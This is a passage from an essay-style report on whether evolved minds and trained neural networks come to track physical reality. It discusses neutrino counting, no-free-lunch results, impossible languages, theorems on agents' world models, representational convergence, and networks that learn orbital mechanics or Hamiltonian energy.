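They also reject the choice between tracking truth and tracking fitness. A gazelle gains fitness by detecting cheetahs, just as a bakery makes money by selling bread, so they see no sense in saying that selection favoured the gazelle for its fitness and not for its accuracy. They accept that accuracy takes resources, and that selection will favour rough methods that use fewer resources where those work well enough. This is consistent with the game in which the simple agent won.

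In their view, science gets its support indirectly. People judge scientific claims by evidence and arguments that must survive the same scrutiny as everyday beliefs. If everyday faculties are at all trustworthy, people can use them to find errors those faculties make, as when they check an optical illusion with a ruler.

### Evolved biases in science

Scientists bring the biases of everyday thinking to their work. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt argued in 2007 that people sort the world into intuitive categories, such as person, animal and artefact, which only had to be useful to our ancestors. Science has moved away from these categories, but De Cruz and De Smedt think they still influence which questions scientists ask. Their example was research on human evolution, in which researchers study their own species. Intuition had a similar influence on the students in Shtulman's experiments,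 who were slower to accept scientific statements that conflicted with it.

In their 2012 paper *Evolved cognitive biases and the epistemic status of scientific beliefs*, De Cruz and De Smedt used a mathematical model to argue that science need not drift back to what comes naturally, even if everyone feels that pull. They concluded that when people pass on scientific knowledge, their representations can improve in a wide range of conditions, and could still do so if human faculties were less accurate than they are.

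A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how this could happen. Suppose we can score each person's version of a theory, and intuition makes learners' versions worse than their teacher's by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If there are three learners and the next generation copies the best of them, that version is on average 0.85 points better than a typical learner's, so the theory still gets worse by 0.15 points. With a hundred learners, the best version is about 2.5 points better than a typical one, so the theory improves by about 1.5 points per generation, even though about 84 per cent of learners make it worse.

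This works only if the next generation can tell which version is best. If people judged theories by how natural they feel, a larger community would only find more mistakes that feel natural. People need a test that is free of this bias, and for particles that test has to come from instruments.

### From dials to leptons

A Milvian bridge is an argument from our ancestors' evolutionary success to the truth of some of our beliefs. Such an argument supports what we believe about dials, photographs and numbers on a screen, because people evolved to see where a middle-sized thing is and whether it has moved. It does not extend to leptons, since the harder step is to infer what moves the dial.

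Sometimes people can check an instrument directly. In 1609 Galileo showed Venetian senators ships through his telescope about two hours before anyone could see them with the naked eye. When the ships came closer, everyone could confirm what the telescope had shown. A few months later he found moons around Jupiter, which nobody could check up close. He assumed that the telescope worked the same way at that distance, though philosophers of his time commonly held that the heavens were made of different stuff.

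The philosopher Ian Hacking described a better check for microscopes. Technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see with the naked eye, and make it in metal. The grid and its letters reappear under microscopes that work by quite different physical processes. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if all these instruments produced the same grid as an artefact, and the technicians know what it should look like because they made it.

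Physicists can't make a large neutrino and shrink it, so they rely more on agreement between different methods. From 1989, experiments at the LEP accelerator near Geneva produced millions of Z particles, which decay almost at once. The more ways a particle has to decay, the shorter its life and the less sharply defined its mass. The spread in the Z's mass was about 2,495 MeV, and decays into particles that the detectors could register accounted for all but 499 MeV of it. Theory gives 167 MeV for each kind of light neutrino, and

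499 / 167 ≈ 2.99.

More exact figures give 2.984 ± 0.008. So physicists counted three kinds of neutrino without detecting any. Cosmologists have estimated the number in a different way, since more kinds of neutrino would have made the early universe expand faster and changed the pattern in the oldest light. In 2018 the Planck satellite team reported 2.99 ± 0.17.

Agreement between two methods is strong evidence if they fail independently. If each goes wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred, and even then they would usually give different answers. But methods are rarely that independent. The LEP and Planck teams relied on the same theory of how neutrinos interact, and an error in it could have affected both results.

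These methods also don't reveal what neutrinos are like in themselves. Hermann von Helmholtz, who helped establish the conservation of energy, argued in 1878 that sensations are signs of things and not pictures of them. A sign need not resemble what it stands for, as long as the same thing in the same circumstances produces the same sign. The agent with four territories needed only signs of this kind, and they are enough for physics too. A physicist can learn from a 3 on a screen that there are three kinds of neutrino without perceiving anything that looks like one, provided that four kinds would have produced a different number.

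When this chain breaks, people may be able to find the broken link with ordinary eyes and hands. In September 2011, physicists of the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from Geneva to a laboratory in Italy, 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Another team in the same laboratory then timed neutrinos with its own detector and found nothing unusual. The OPERA physicists checked their equipment and found a fibre-optic cable that was not fully plugged in.

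## When training must produce a model of the world

Training can reward a neural network for knowing about neutrinos, which natural selection never did for people. A language model, a network trained to predict text, is more accurate on physics textbooks if its internal states distinguish leptons from other particles. Chomsky argued that selection could not have prepared people for physics, because physics came too late and made no difference to reproduction. Neither reason applies to the network, but it learns from textbooks written by people who already had the concepts.

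### Training compared with natural selection

Selection rewards leaving descendants, whereas training usually rewards accurate output. In the earlier example, a snake causes one in fifty of the rustles an animal hears in the grass, and selection favours running every time over never running. A network trained in the usual way to predict snakes does best by giving each rustle the correct 2 per cent chance of being a snake. Its designers could deliberately make it overestimate that chance by penalising missed snakes more heavily.

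A language model's accuracy is measured against text, though, and text can be wrong. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it isn't. A model that learns only to predict what people write does best by repeating this claim wherever people would.

Natural selection shapes animals to the environments their ancestors lived in, and training fits a network to its training examples. Neither directly penalises mistakes that would show up only elsewhere. A frog that readily swallows lead pellets comes to no harm in a pond without them. Likewise, a network that recognises cows by the grass behind them makes no errors until it has to classify a cow on a beach.

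Both processes also leave the internal workings largely undetermined. Swapping two units in a layer of a network, along with their connections, doesn't change the output for any input. More seriously, two networks can agree on every training example while relying on different features, because those features happen to occur together in the training data.

Evolution and training differ in two ways that limit the comparison. Evolution changes genes, which help build a brain that does much of its learning after birth, while training sets a network's connections directly and so corresponds to both evolution and childhood learning. Brains also need a lot of energy. An adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so selection tends to favor dropping distinctions that don't help enough to justify the energy they use. In a network of fixed size, an extra distinction usually requires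 little or no additional computation, so the network may keep more of them.

### No free lunch

How well a network handles unseen inputs depends on its inductive bias. Suppose, for example, that mushrooms differ in only three ways: the cap is red or brown, spotted or plain, and flat or round. That makes eight kinds, each either edible or poisonous, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible worlds. A learner has tested six kinds and has to predict the other two.

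1. The six results rule out all but four worlds. In one world both remaining kinds are edible, in one both are poisonous, and in the other two only one of them is edible.
2. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one of the four worlds, about one kind in two of them, and about neither in the last.
3. So if the four worlds are equally likely, it is right half the time on average, and could have tossed a coin.

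Averaged over all possible worlds, no learner beats chance on cases it has not seen. A learner that always predicted the opposite of what experience suggests would do just as well as one that followed experience. David Wolpert proved a general version of this result, known as a no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996.

A learner does better only if its bias suits its world. Suppose only one of the three features determines whether a mushroom is poisonous. For example, all red mushrooms might be poisonous and all brown ones safe. There are six such worlds. A learner that considers only these six needs at most three well-chosen tests to predict every remaining kind correctly. But if the poison depends on a combination of colour and shape, the same learner will never find the rule.

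Peirce argued that people could not guess nature's laws unless their minds were inclined towards the truth, and Wolpert's theorem supports a version of that claim for every learner. It does not show that the inclination must be inborn or very specific. The theorem averages over all possible worlds equally, and in nearly all of them the answers follow no pattern. In our world, a general preference for simple patterns may help a learner a great deal.

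Designers also give networks more specific biases. Many networks that classify pictures apply the same weights to every part of the picture, so what they learn about cats in one corner also applies in the others. This helps because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. The bias fits the world because its designers already knew this.

### Chomsky's impossible languages

Chomsky thinks language models have the wrong bias, or hardly any. In a 2023 newspaper essay with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, he objected that the models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. An impossible language is one that children could not acquire in the normal way, because its rules break universal grammar. It might, for instance, negate a sentence by adding "no" after the third word, whatever that word is.

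The models predict sentences they have never seen far better than chance, so they must have some bias, and Chomsky would be wrong if he meant that they have none. Whether their bias resembles a child's is the more interesting question.

Evidence about the human limit is thin. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes a 1993 study in which researchers taught Berber and an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. Neither Christopher nor the control groups could learn the rules of Epun that ignored sentence structure. But these people already spoke other languages, which may have affected what they could learn. As *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) points out, nobody can run the decisive experiment, because raising children on an impossible language would be deeply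 unethical.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on English and on altered versions of English that they considered impossible as human languages. In some versions they shuffled or reversed words. In another, they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb. The models trained on ordinary English reached better predictions in fewer training steps. Models also learned normal verb agreement better than agreement that depends on counting words.

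Random shuffling is an unfair test of a learner's bias because it can add uncertainty that no learner could remove. A ten-word sentence has about 3.6 million orderings, so shuffling it can add nearly 22 bits. Reversing a sentence or moving a marker by a fixed rule is fairer because a reader can undo the change exactly, so it adds no uncertainty.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) reviews the experiments and similarly concludes that models often learn real languages and many impossible ones equally well, and that the impossible languages that are harder for them to learn are just more complex or random. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that the method of Kallini and colleagues does not generalise to other languages. Each real language was about as easy to learn as its impossible variants, and sometimes harder.

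By contrast, *Language models as tools* cites several papers in which models learned possible languages more efficiently than impossible ones, and proposes using models to investigate which languages are possible. That would be useful only if the models' limits matched human ones, and the results across languages give reason to doubt that they do. GPT-2 does seem to learn English more easily than some altered forms of English, but this isn't yet evidence of anything like universal grammar.

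Chomsky's objection that language models don't explain how humans acquire language matters less for physics. A network with a nonhuman bias could still track features of the world. Its bias might even suit particles better than a human one does, since particles, unlike languages, didn't have to be learnable by children.

### Agents that cope with change

A network with a bias that suits the world might still learn only a set of useful tricks. Researchers have therefore tried to prove that a system that performs well enough must have learned how its environment works. Their theorems concern agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

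Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision. Someone then changes the environment, perhaps by fixing one of its variables, and tells the agent what changed. The agent has to decide well without more practice. Richens and Everitt prove that if it makes the best decision after every such change, then in almost all environments we can reconstruct a causal model from its policy. That model includes every variable that affects the outcome, along with the causal links between them and their probabilities.

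For example, suppose that an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether it will rain. Rain has a natural chance p, which we don't know. We tell the agent that a machine will make it rain with probability q, and that otherwise nature will take its course. The chance of rain is now

q + (1 − q)p,

and the best guess switches from "dry" to "rain" when this passes one half. If we raise q slowly and the agent switches at 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.2. We have learned the chance of rain just by watching the agent's guesses.

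The agent also has to distinguish causes from signs. A falling barometer normally means rain is likely. If we push the needle down by hand and tell the agent, it should ignore the reading. An agent that had learned only that low readings go with rain would still expect rain.

Every real agent falls short of the best possible agent by some amount, called its regret. Richens and Everitt show that if the regret is small, we can still reconstruct an approximate causal model, though it may miss some weak causes, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for good decisions.

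An agent that copes with all these changes comes close to tracking the world in this report's sense, because it copes with conditions that did not shape it. But the theorem assumes this ability without explaining how an agent could get it. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that training may not be enough, since an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Their theorem also does not cover agents whose actions affect the outcome by changing the environment.

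### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that do change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states. In each state s the agent can take an action a, which leads to each state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities.

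The agent receives goals with up to n steps, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", or a choice between several such sequences. It has to satisfy a regret bound, which means that for every goal

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best agent succeeds.

If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

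Suppose that a robot has a button that opens a door 70 per cent of the time. We can find that number from the robot's choices:

1. We offer the robot two goals, and its first action commits it to one of them. Either the door must open at most r times in ten presses, or it must open more than r times.
2. We start with r at 0 and raise it one at a time. At first "more than r" is the better bet, and later "at most r" is.
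3. "More than 6" succeeds 65 per cent of the time, but "more than 7" only 38 per cent. So the best robot switches to "at most r" when r reaches 7.
4. A switch at 7 implies that the button works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time.

With a hundred presses, the range shrinks to about one percentage point. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

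√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.23 for goals of up to 10 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 100. So an agent that can reach more distant goals must have a more accurate model of its environment. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error for goals of up to 100 steps could be nearly five times P.

Agents with only immediate goals need not learn a model of the world. Suppose the robot only ever has to open the door with its next press, and one button works 70 per cent of the time and another works 40 per cent. It should press the first button, as it should if the chances were 99 and 98 per cent, or 2 and 1. Its choice shows which button is better but places no limit on either probability. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind need not reveal anything about the individual probabilities.

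Predicting the next word looks like an immediate goal, so the theorem does not directly cover the early training of a language model. It is more relevant when companies later train models on tasks that take many steps.

Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that violated the regret bound. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still reconstructed the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

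They suggest the theorem might explain how animals came to have world models. An animal that must succeed at many different tasks on the first attempt, because failure could kill it, would have to satisfy a regret bound. This fits the simulations in which animals with many goals evolved more accurate perception than animals with only one.

The theorem shows that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's policy, which is less than the word "contain" suggests. They could do the same with a gigantic table that listed the right action for every goal, although nothing in the table would look like a map of the environment. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown that agents use the model to plan.

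The theorem also assumes that the states are already given. An agent could know exactly how a pendulum's position and speed will change without internally representing the pendulum's energy. So even a perfect world model of this kind might not include the concepts physicists use to describe the same system.

### Only what the goals depend on

Later theorems clarify how much an agent has to know. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that we shouldn't expect an agent to satisfy a regret bound for every goal. It proves that an agent that acts only on its current state and falls short of the best policy will break any such bound on some sufficiently long goal. Small failures can add up, so an agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best agent to complete one step is only 37 per cent as likely to complete a hundred in a row.

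Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on the button and the door, it must have learned roughly how often the button works. It can still succeed with a completely wrong model of the rest of the building, as long as it never relies on that model. Their test takes the true probability as an input, so a tester can use it to check whether an agent has learned that probability, but not to find a probability the tester doesn't already know.

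*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent's regret is low on average, and treats each prediction as a bet. If an event has an 80 per cent chance, betting against it lowers the chance of winning from 80 to 20 per cent. An agent whose regret on such bets averages 3 per cent can bet the wrong way only 4 per cent of the time. But if the chance is 51 per cent, an agent with the same regret could bet the wrong way about three quarters of the time. A competent agent therefore has to make only the distinctions that greatly affect its success. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

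Other work removes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that must infer from its own history which environment it is in, so any model must be in its memory.

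The same limit applied in the earlier example with four territories, where an agent needed to distinguish all four amounts only because its two goals together depended on them. An agent that operates a particle detector may have to distinguish electrons from muons, but booking flights doesn't require this, however well an agent does it.

### Do different networks come to agree?

Another argument for optimism is based on the similarity between networks that learned separately. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues compare pictures and text to two kinds of shadow of the same world. In their view, a network that learned enough from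 either would represent that world.

Researchers can't compare two networks unit by unit, because the units have no common order. They can instead compare which things each network treats as similar:

1. They take about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. They feed the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model.
3. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures that produce the most similar activations in the vision network. They do the same with the captions in the language model.
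4. The score is the average share of these ten neighbours that the two networks have in common. Unrelated networks would score about 1 per cent.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. They also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more the items it represented as similar matched those that vision networks represented as similar, including some networks trained on pictures alone.

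Huh and colleagues explain this convergence partly by the number of tasks. Fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for one, so networks that can do many tasks have less room to differ. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports this by proving that networks must represent the variables underlying their data if they classify optimally on enough tasks and those tasks together depend on all the variables. Huh and colleagues note that convergence has a limit when networks learn from different senses. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so the representations of a network that learned only from touch could not fully match those of one that learned from pictures.

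How similar two networks appear depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some scores rise with a network's size even when the representations have nothing in common. Larger networks describe each item with more numbers, which increases the similarity that arises by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report only the best match between any two layers, so a high score by chance becomes more likely.

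To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the scores. They then counted only similarity that exceeded what shuffling normally produced. They examined 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. In more capable language models, the nearest neighbours of each item more closely matched those in vision networks, but the distances between items did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also tests agreement about relations separately from agreement about distances.

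Agreement about neighbours may be coarse too. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the comparison with larger collections. When only the nearest neighbour counted, agreement between vision and language networks fell fiftyfold as the collection grew, while agreement between networks of the same kind fell at most twofold. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a beagle may be the only other dog, so two networks can agree on it if both can recognise dogs. In a large collection, they would also have to agree on which of a thousand dogs is most like the beagle.

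*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers disagree about what the shared representation is supposed to be, and that similarity depends on the test items as well as the networks.

Networks could also agree because they learned from the same people. People choose what to photograph and how to describe it, and Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to the training data. If people photograph whales in the sea and mention them together with sharks, a vision network and a language model may both put whales near sharks, even though whales are mammals. Two networks that learned from the internet may well share its mistakes. Agreement between a network that learned only from instrument readings and one that learned only from text would be stronger evidence that they track the world.

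### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, has suggested why even learners with different data might arrive at the same concepts. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far from it, so a short summary is enough for most purposes. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide range of learners would find the same summaries useful.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. A natural latent is a variable that summarises what several parts of the world have in common. It has to meet two conditions, at least approximately:

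- Once we know the variable, one part gives us no further information about the others.
- We can work out the variable even without seeing all the parts.

Suppose two people each toss the same bent coin a thousand times. Once we know the coin's bias, meaning how often it lands heads in the long run, one person's results don't help us predict the other's. We can also estimate the bias from either person's results, usually to within about three percentage points, so the bias is a natural latent.

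*Natural Latents* offers two reasons why different systems might represent such variables. A system that can pass on only a little information will tend to keep the smallest summary that connects the parts. A system that can't depend on any single observation will tend to use what it can recover from several. The paper presents these as intuitions about what to expect where natural latents exist, and does not prove that learners will find them. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's earlier work in 2023 and thought his theorems did not establish his main claims and the hypothesis needed more experiments.

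The idea suits energy quite well. The molecules of a gas in a sealed, insulated box collide so often that a rough measurement of their positions soon becomes useless for predicting where they will be. The total energy stays the same, so an observer could estimate it from suitable measurements made either earlier or later. If she knows the energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, the earlier measurements give her almost no further help in predicting the later ones.

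The kind of particle is a harder case. A learner with data only from the iron experiment could predict all of that data without distinguishing muons from Yukawa's particles. Likewise, a network trained on data from the gas might never represent the gas's energy if something cruder predicts the training examples well enough.

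## Whether trained networks find physical quantities

A language model can identify the tau as a lepton, but it learned this from physicists' writing, so its correct answer is no evidence that a network would arrive at the concept independently. Physicists also train networks to sort particle tracks into electrons and muons, but they supply the correct labels for that training too.

To test whether networks discover physical quantities, researchers train them on measurements, such as the positions of planets, and then look for the quantities inside the networks. These measurements still depend partly on human concepts, because researchers choose what to measure and usually calculate the values from known laws so that they know what the network should find.

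### A network that predicts planets

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets. They wrote each system as a list of positions at regular intervals and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position. The network had 109 million weights, about as many as a small early language model.

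For solar systems outside its training data, the transformer predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) Planets move so little between observations that guessing each one stays where it is would already score about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's, and it remained far more accurate when it predicted a hundred steps in a row.

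Kepler could also predict where planets would go, because he had found that they move in ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, which also explains tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had learned Newton's force law or only how to predict orbits.

They devised a test that they call an inductive bias probe. It works like this:

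1. The researchers choose a world model to test for. In Newton's, the state of a solar system at any moment consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies.
2. They invent 100 small tasks with 100 examples each. In every task, the right answer depends only on the state, but each task uses a different formula.
3. They train a separate copy of the network on each task.
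4. They give all the copies the same new orbits and record the answers.
5. They compare the answers for pairs of orbits. If the network generalises from Newton's state, its copies should answer alike when two orbits are in similar states, and differently when the states are different. A reference model that receives the true state shows how alike the answers should be.

Many formulas fit a hundred examples, so the copies' answers for new orbits depend on the network's inductive bias. The transformer did badly, because its copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

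### The force laws it seemed to follow

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They searched by computer for a short formula that fitted its predictions, using five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies. The right answer is that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula each time:

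| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance. Their values also can't vary by more than a factor of about two, whatever the masses are, while the real force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple reference model the true states, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

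The search program could combine only a few operations, including sines and cosines, and it returns its best attempt even if no short formula fits. So a formula containing the cosine of a cosine doesn't mean that the network was calculating one. The table is good evidence that the predictions followed no simple law, but we can learn little from it about what the network was doing instead.

The test was also somewhat unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could work out the force on the planet from its path alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test path in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be worked out from the bodies' movements. For this network, the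 search returned m₁ × e^(−r), which gets weaker with distance but is not Newton's law.

In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and the size of the force at ten points, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models had to predict the remaining values, and most of their answers were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data, so a model may be able to state a law without recognising numbers that follow it. But the test covered only five solar systems, and companies have released much more capable models since these mid-2025 systems.

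### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran their probe on the board game Othello too, in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games. The networks never saw a board, but their preferred next move was nearly always legal. (The paper gives about 90 per cent in one place and over 99 per cent in another.)

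Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. In any new task that depends only on the board, a network that generalises from the board should treat games with the same board alike and distinguish games with different boards. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating same-board games alike and 0.62 for distinguishing games with different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training it to predict moves had not improved the first score and had lowered the second.

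The network was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. Similarly, an agent with a single goal doesn't need to distinguish two amounts of food that are equally good for it.

Yet the networks had learned something about the board. After further training to predict which player had more pieces, the transformer already trained on moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one without that earlier training. It seems to have represented the board well enough to help with a new task, but not to have relied mainly on that representation when generalising.

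### Three changes that brought out a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the planetary network had failed, and found three things to change.

The first was how the network received positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. Neighbouring bins therefore began no more alike than distant ones, and training only partly fixed this. Liu and colleagues found that, after training, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from a bin's numbers had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. This distortion makes it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

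Using fewer bins helped a great deal. In small experiments with a simple wave, the unexplained share of the variation was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the map two and a half times worse, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. Liu and colleagues could also avoid the problem entirely by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

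This caused a second problem. A network that predicts a whole orbit uses each prediction as an input for the next, so small errors grow. Simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. When these errors were a suitable size, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted better than networks that used bins, for every amount of data tested.

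They still showed no precise sign of Newton's force. That appeared only after the third change, which was to let the network see just the last two positions instead of the last hundred. Two are enough in Newton's mechanics, because the next position is approximately

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration and Δt is the time between observations. For example, a body that was at 10 and is now at 12 will reach 14 if nothing pulls on it. If it reaches only 13, something pulled it back by 1.

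Liu and colleagues looked for the force with a linear probe, which is a straight-line formula that estimates a quantity from a network's activations. The best probe reached an R² of about 0.999 in the network given two positions and about 0.9 in the network given a hundred. Probes recovered the measurements of an ellipse, such as half its length and half its width, less well from the first network and almost perfectly from the second. The second network had apparently represented orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did, and it also predicted them more accurately than the first.

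The result with two positions is less surprising than it looks, because in the equation above the acceleration is the predicted position minus a simple combination of the two inputs. A network that predicts well from two positions almost has to contain the direction and size of the pull in some form, since they make up most of what it must add to that combination. Liu and colleagues say that their three biases assume little about the law to be learned, but they chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need no more.

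### A network with Newton's laws of motion built in

An earlier network had recovered the law of gravity with much more help. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used thirty years of positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) and a graph network, which treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a connection. Part of the network calculated a "force" for each of the 465 pairs from the distance between the two bodies. The program then applied Newton's laws of motion by making the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite, adding up the forces on each body, and dividing the total by an adjustable number that served as the body's mass.

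After training, Lemos and colleagues searched for a short formula that matched the part of the network that calculated forces. Newton's law of gravity had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than a hundred million candidates. The network's estimates of the masses were off by about 9 per cent on average. When they replaced the force calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network did.

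The learned masses of Mercury and Venus were inaccurate. Neither planet has a moon, so they barely affect the motion of anything else in the data. No network can learn a mass that makes no difference to the measurements.

Lemos and colleagues stress that they succeeded only because of the assumptions they had built in, including Newton's laws of motion. Newton also needed those laws to work out the law of gravity from the planets' orbits, so this is a fair test of whether a network can find the law once it has the idea of force, but not of whether it would come up with that idea. The data also contained some theory, because the NASA service that supplied the positions calculates them from gravitational theory fitted to observations.

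### Why staying constant is not enough

Lemos and colleagues had specified in their program what a force does. Training a network just to find whatever stays constant would require specifying less, but it is not enough to identify energy, as the example of a mass on a spring shows.

Suppose that the mass is 1, the stiffness of the spring is 1 and there is no friction. If x is the distance from the resting point and p is the momentum, the energy is

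H = (p² + x²)/2.

If we pull the mass out by 1 and let go, then x = cos t and p = −sin t, so H is always ½. Any function of H is therefore constant too. For example, H² is always ¼. Similarly, the energy per unit of mass of a planet orbiting a given sun depends only on the length of its ellipse, so Liu's long-memory network had found something that contains the same information as energy. Conservation alone gives no reason to prefer one of these quantities to another.

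Physicists ask more of energy than that it stay constant. In Hamilton's equations, a nineteenth-century form of Newton's mechanics, the energy also determines how the system moves:

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x.

For the spring, these give dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −x, which is correct. If we put H² in place of H, we get

dx/dt = 2Hp and dp/dt = −2Hx.

The mass then follows the same path 2H times as fast. If we pull it out by 1, H is ½ and the speed happens to be right. If we pull it out by 2, H is 2 and the mass moves four times as fast as it should. A real spring takes the same time for a wide swing as for a narrow one, so timing swings of different widths shows that H² is wrong.

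In general, a function f(H) makes the mass move f′(H) times as fast as it should. For the speed to be right at every energy, f′(H) must always be 1, which means that

f(H) = H + constant.

Adding a constant to the energy doesn't change the motion, just as measuring a shelf's height from the street instead of the floor doesn't move the shelf. A network that fits Hamilton's equations exactly, with a fixed clock and the correct momentum, must therefore have found the energy up to a constant. But if it receives velocity instead of momentum, and the mass is 2, it will find half the energy.

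### Networks that learn an energy

In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) turned this into a training method. Their network takes in the position and momentum and outputs a single number, H. The program calculates how H would change if the position or momentum changed slightly, and puts the results into Hamilton's equations. The error is the difference between the motion those equations give and the motion in the data, so the network is trained without being given the energy.

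For the spring, the Hamiltonian network and an ordinary one were trained on 25 short, noisy recordings. They were about equally accurate at predicting the motion from one moment to the next. But over a long simulation, the ordinary network's spring slowly gained or lost energy, and its energy error was about 450 times as large as the Hamiltonian network's. The number the Hamiltonian network learned matched the true energy apart from a constant, as expected from the algebra.

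The network learned the right formula for the spring's energy, but Greydanus and colleagues supplied the idea that such a quantity exists when they designed the network to calculate all the motion from one number. Physicists from Leibniz to Helmholtz had worked that idea out. The network also has to use it where it doesn't apply. A real pendulum gradually loses energy to friction, but the network trained on one predicted that it would keep swinging.

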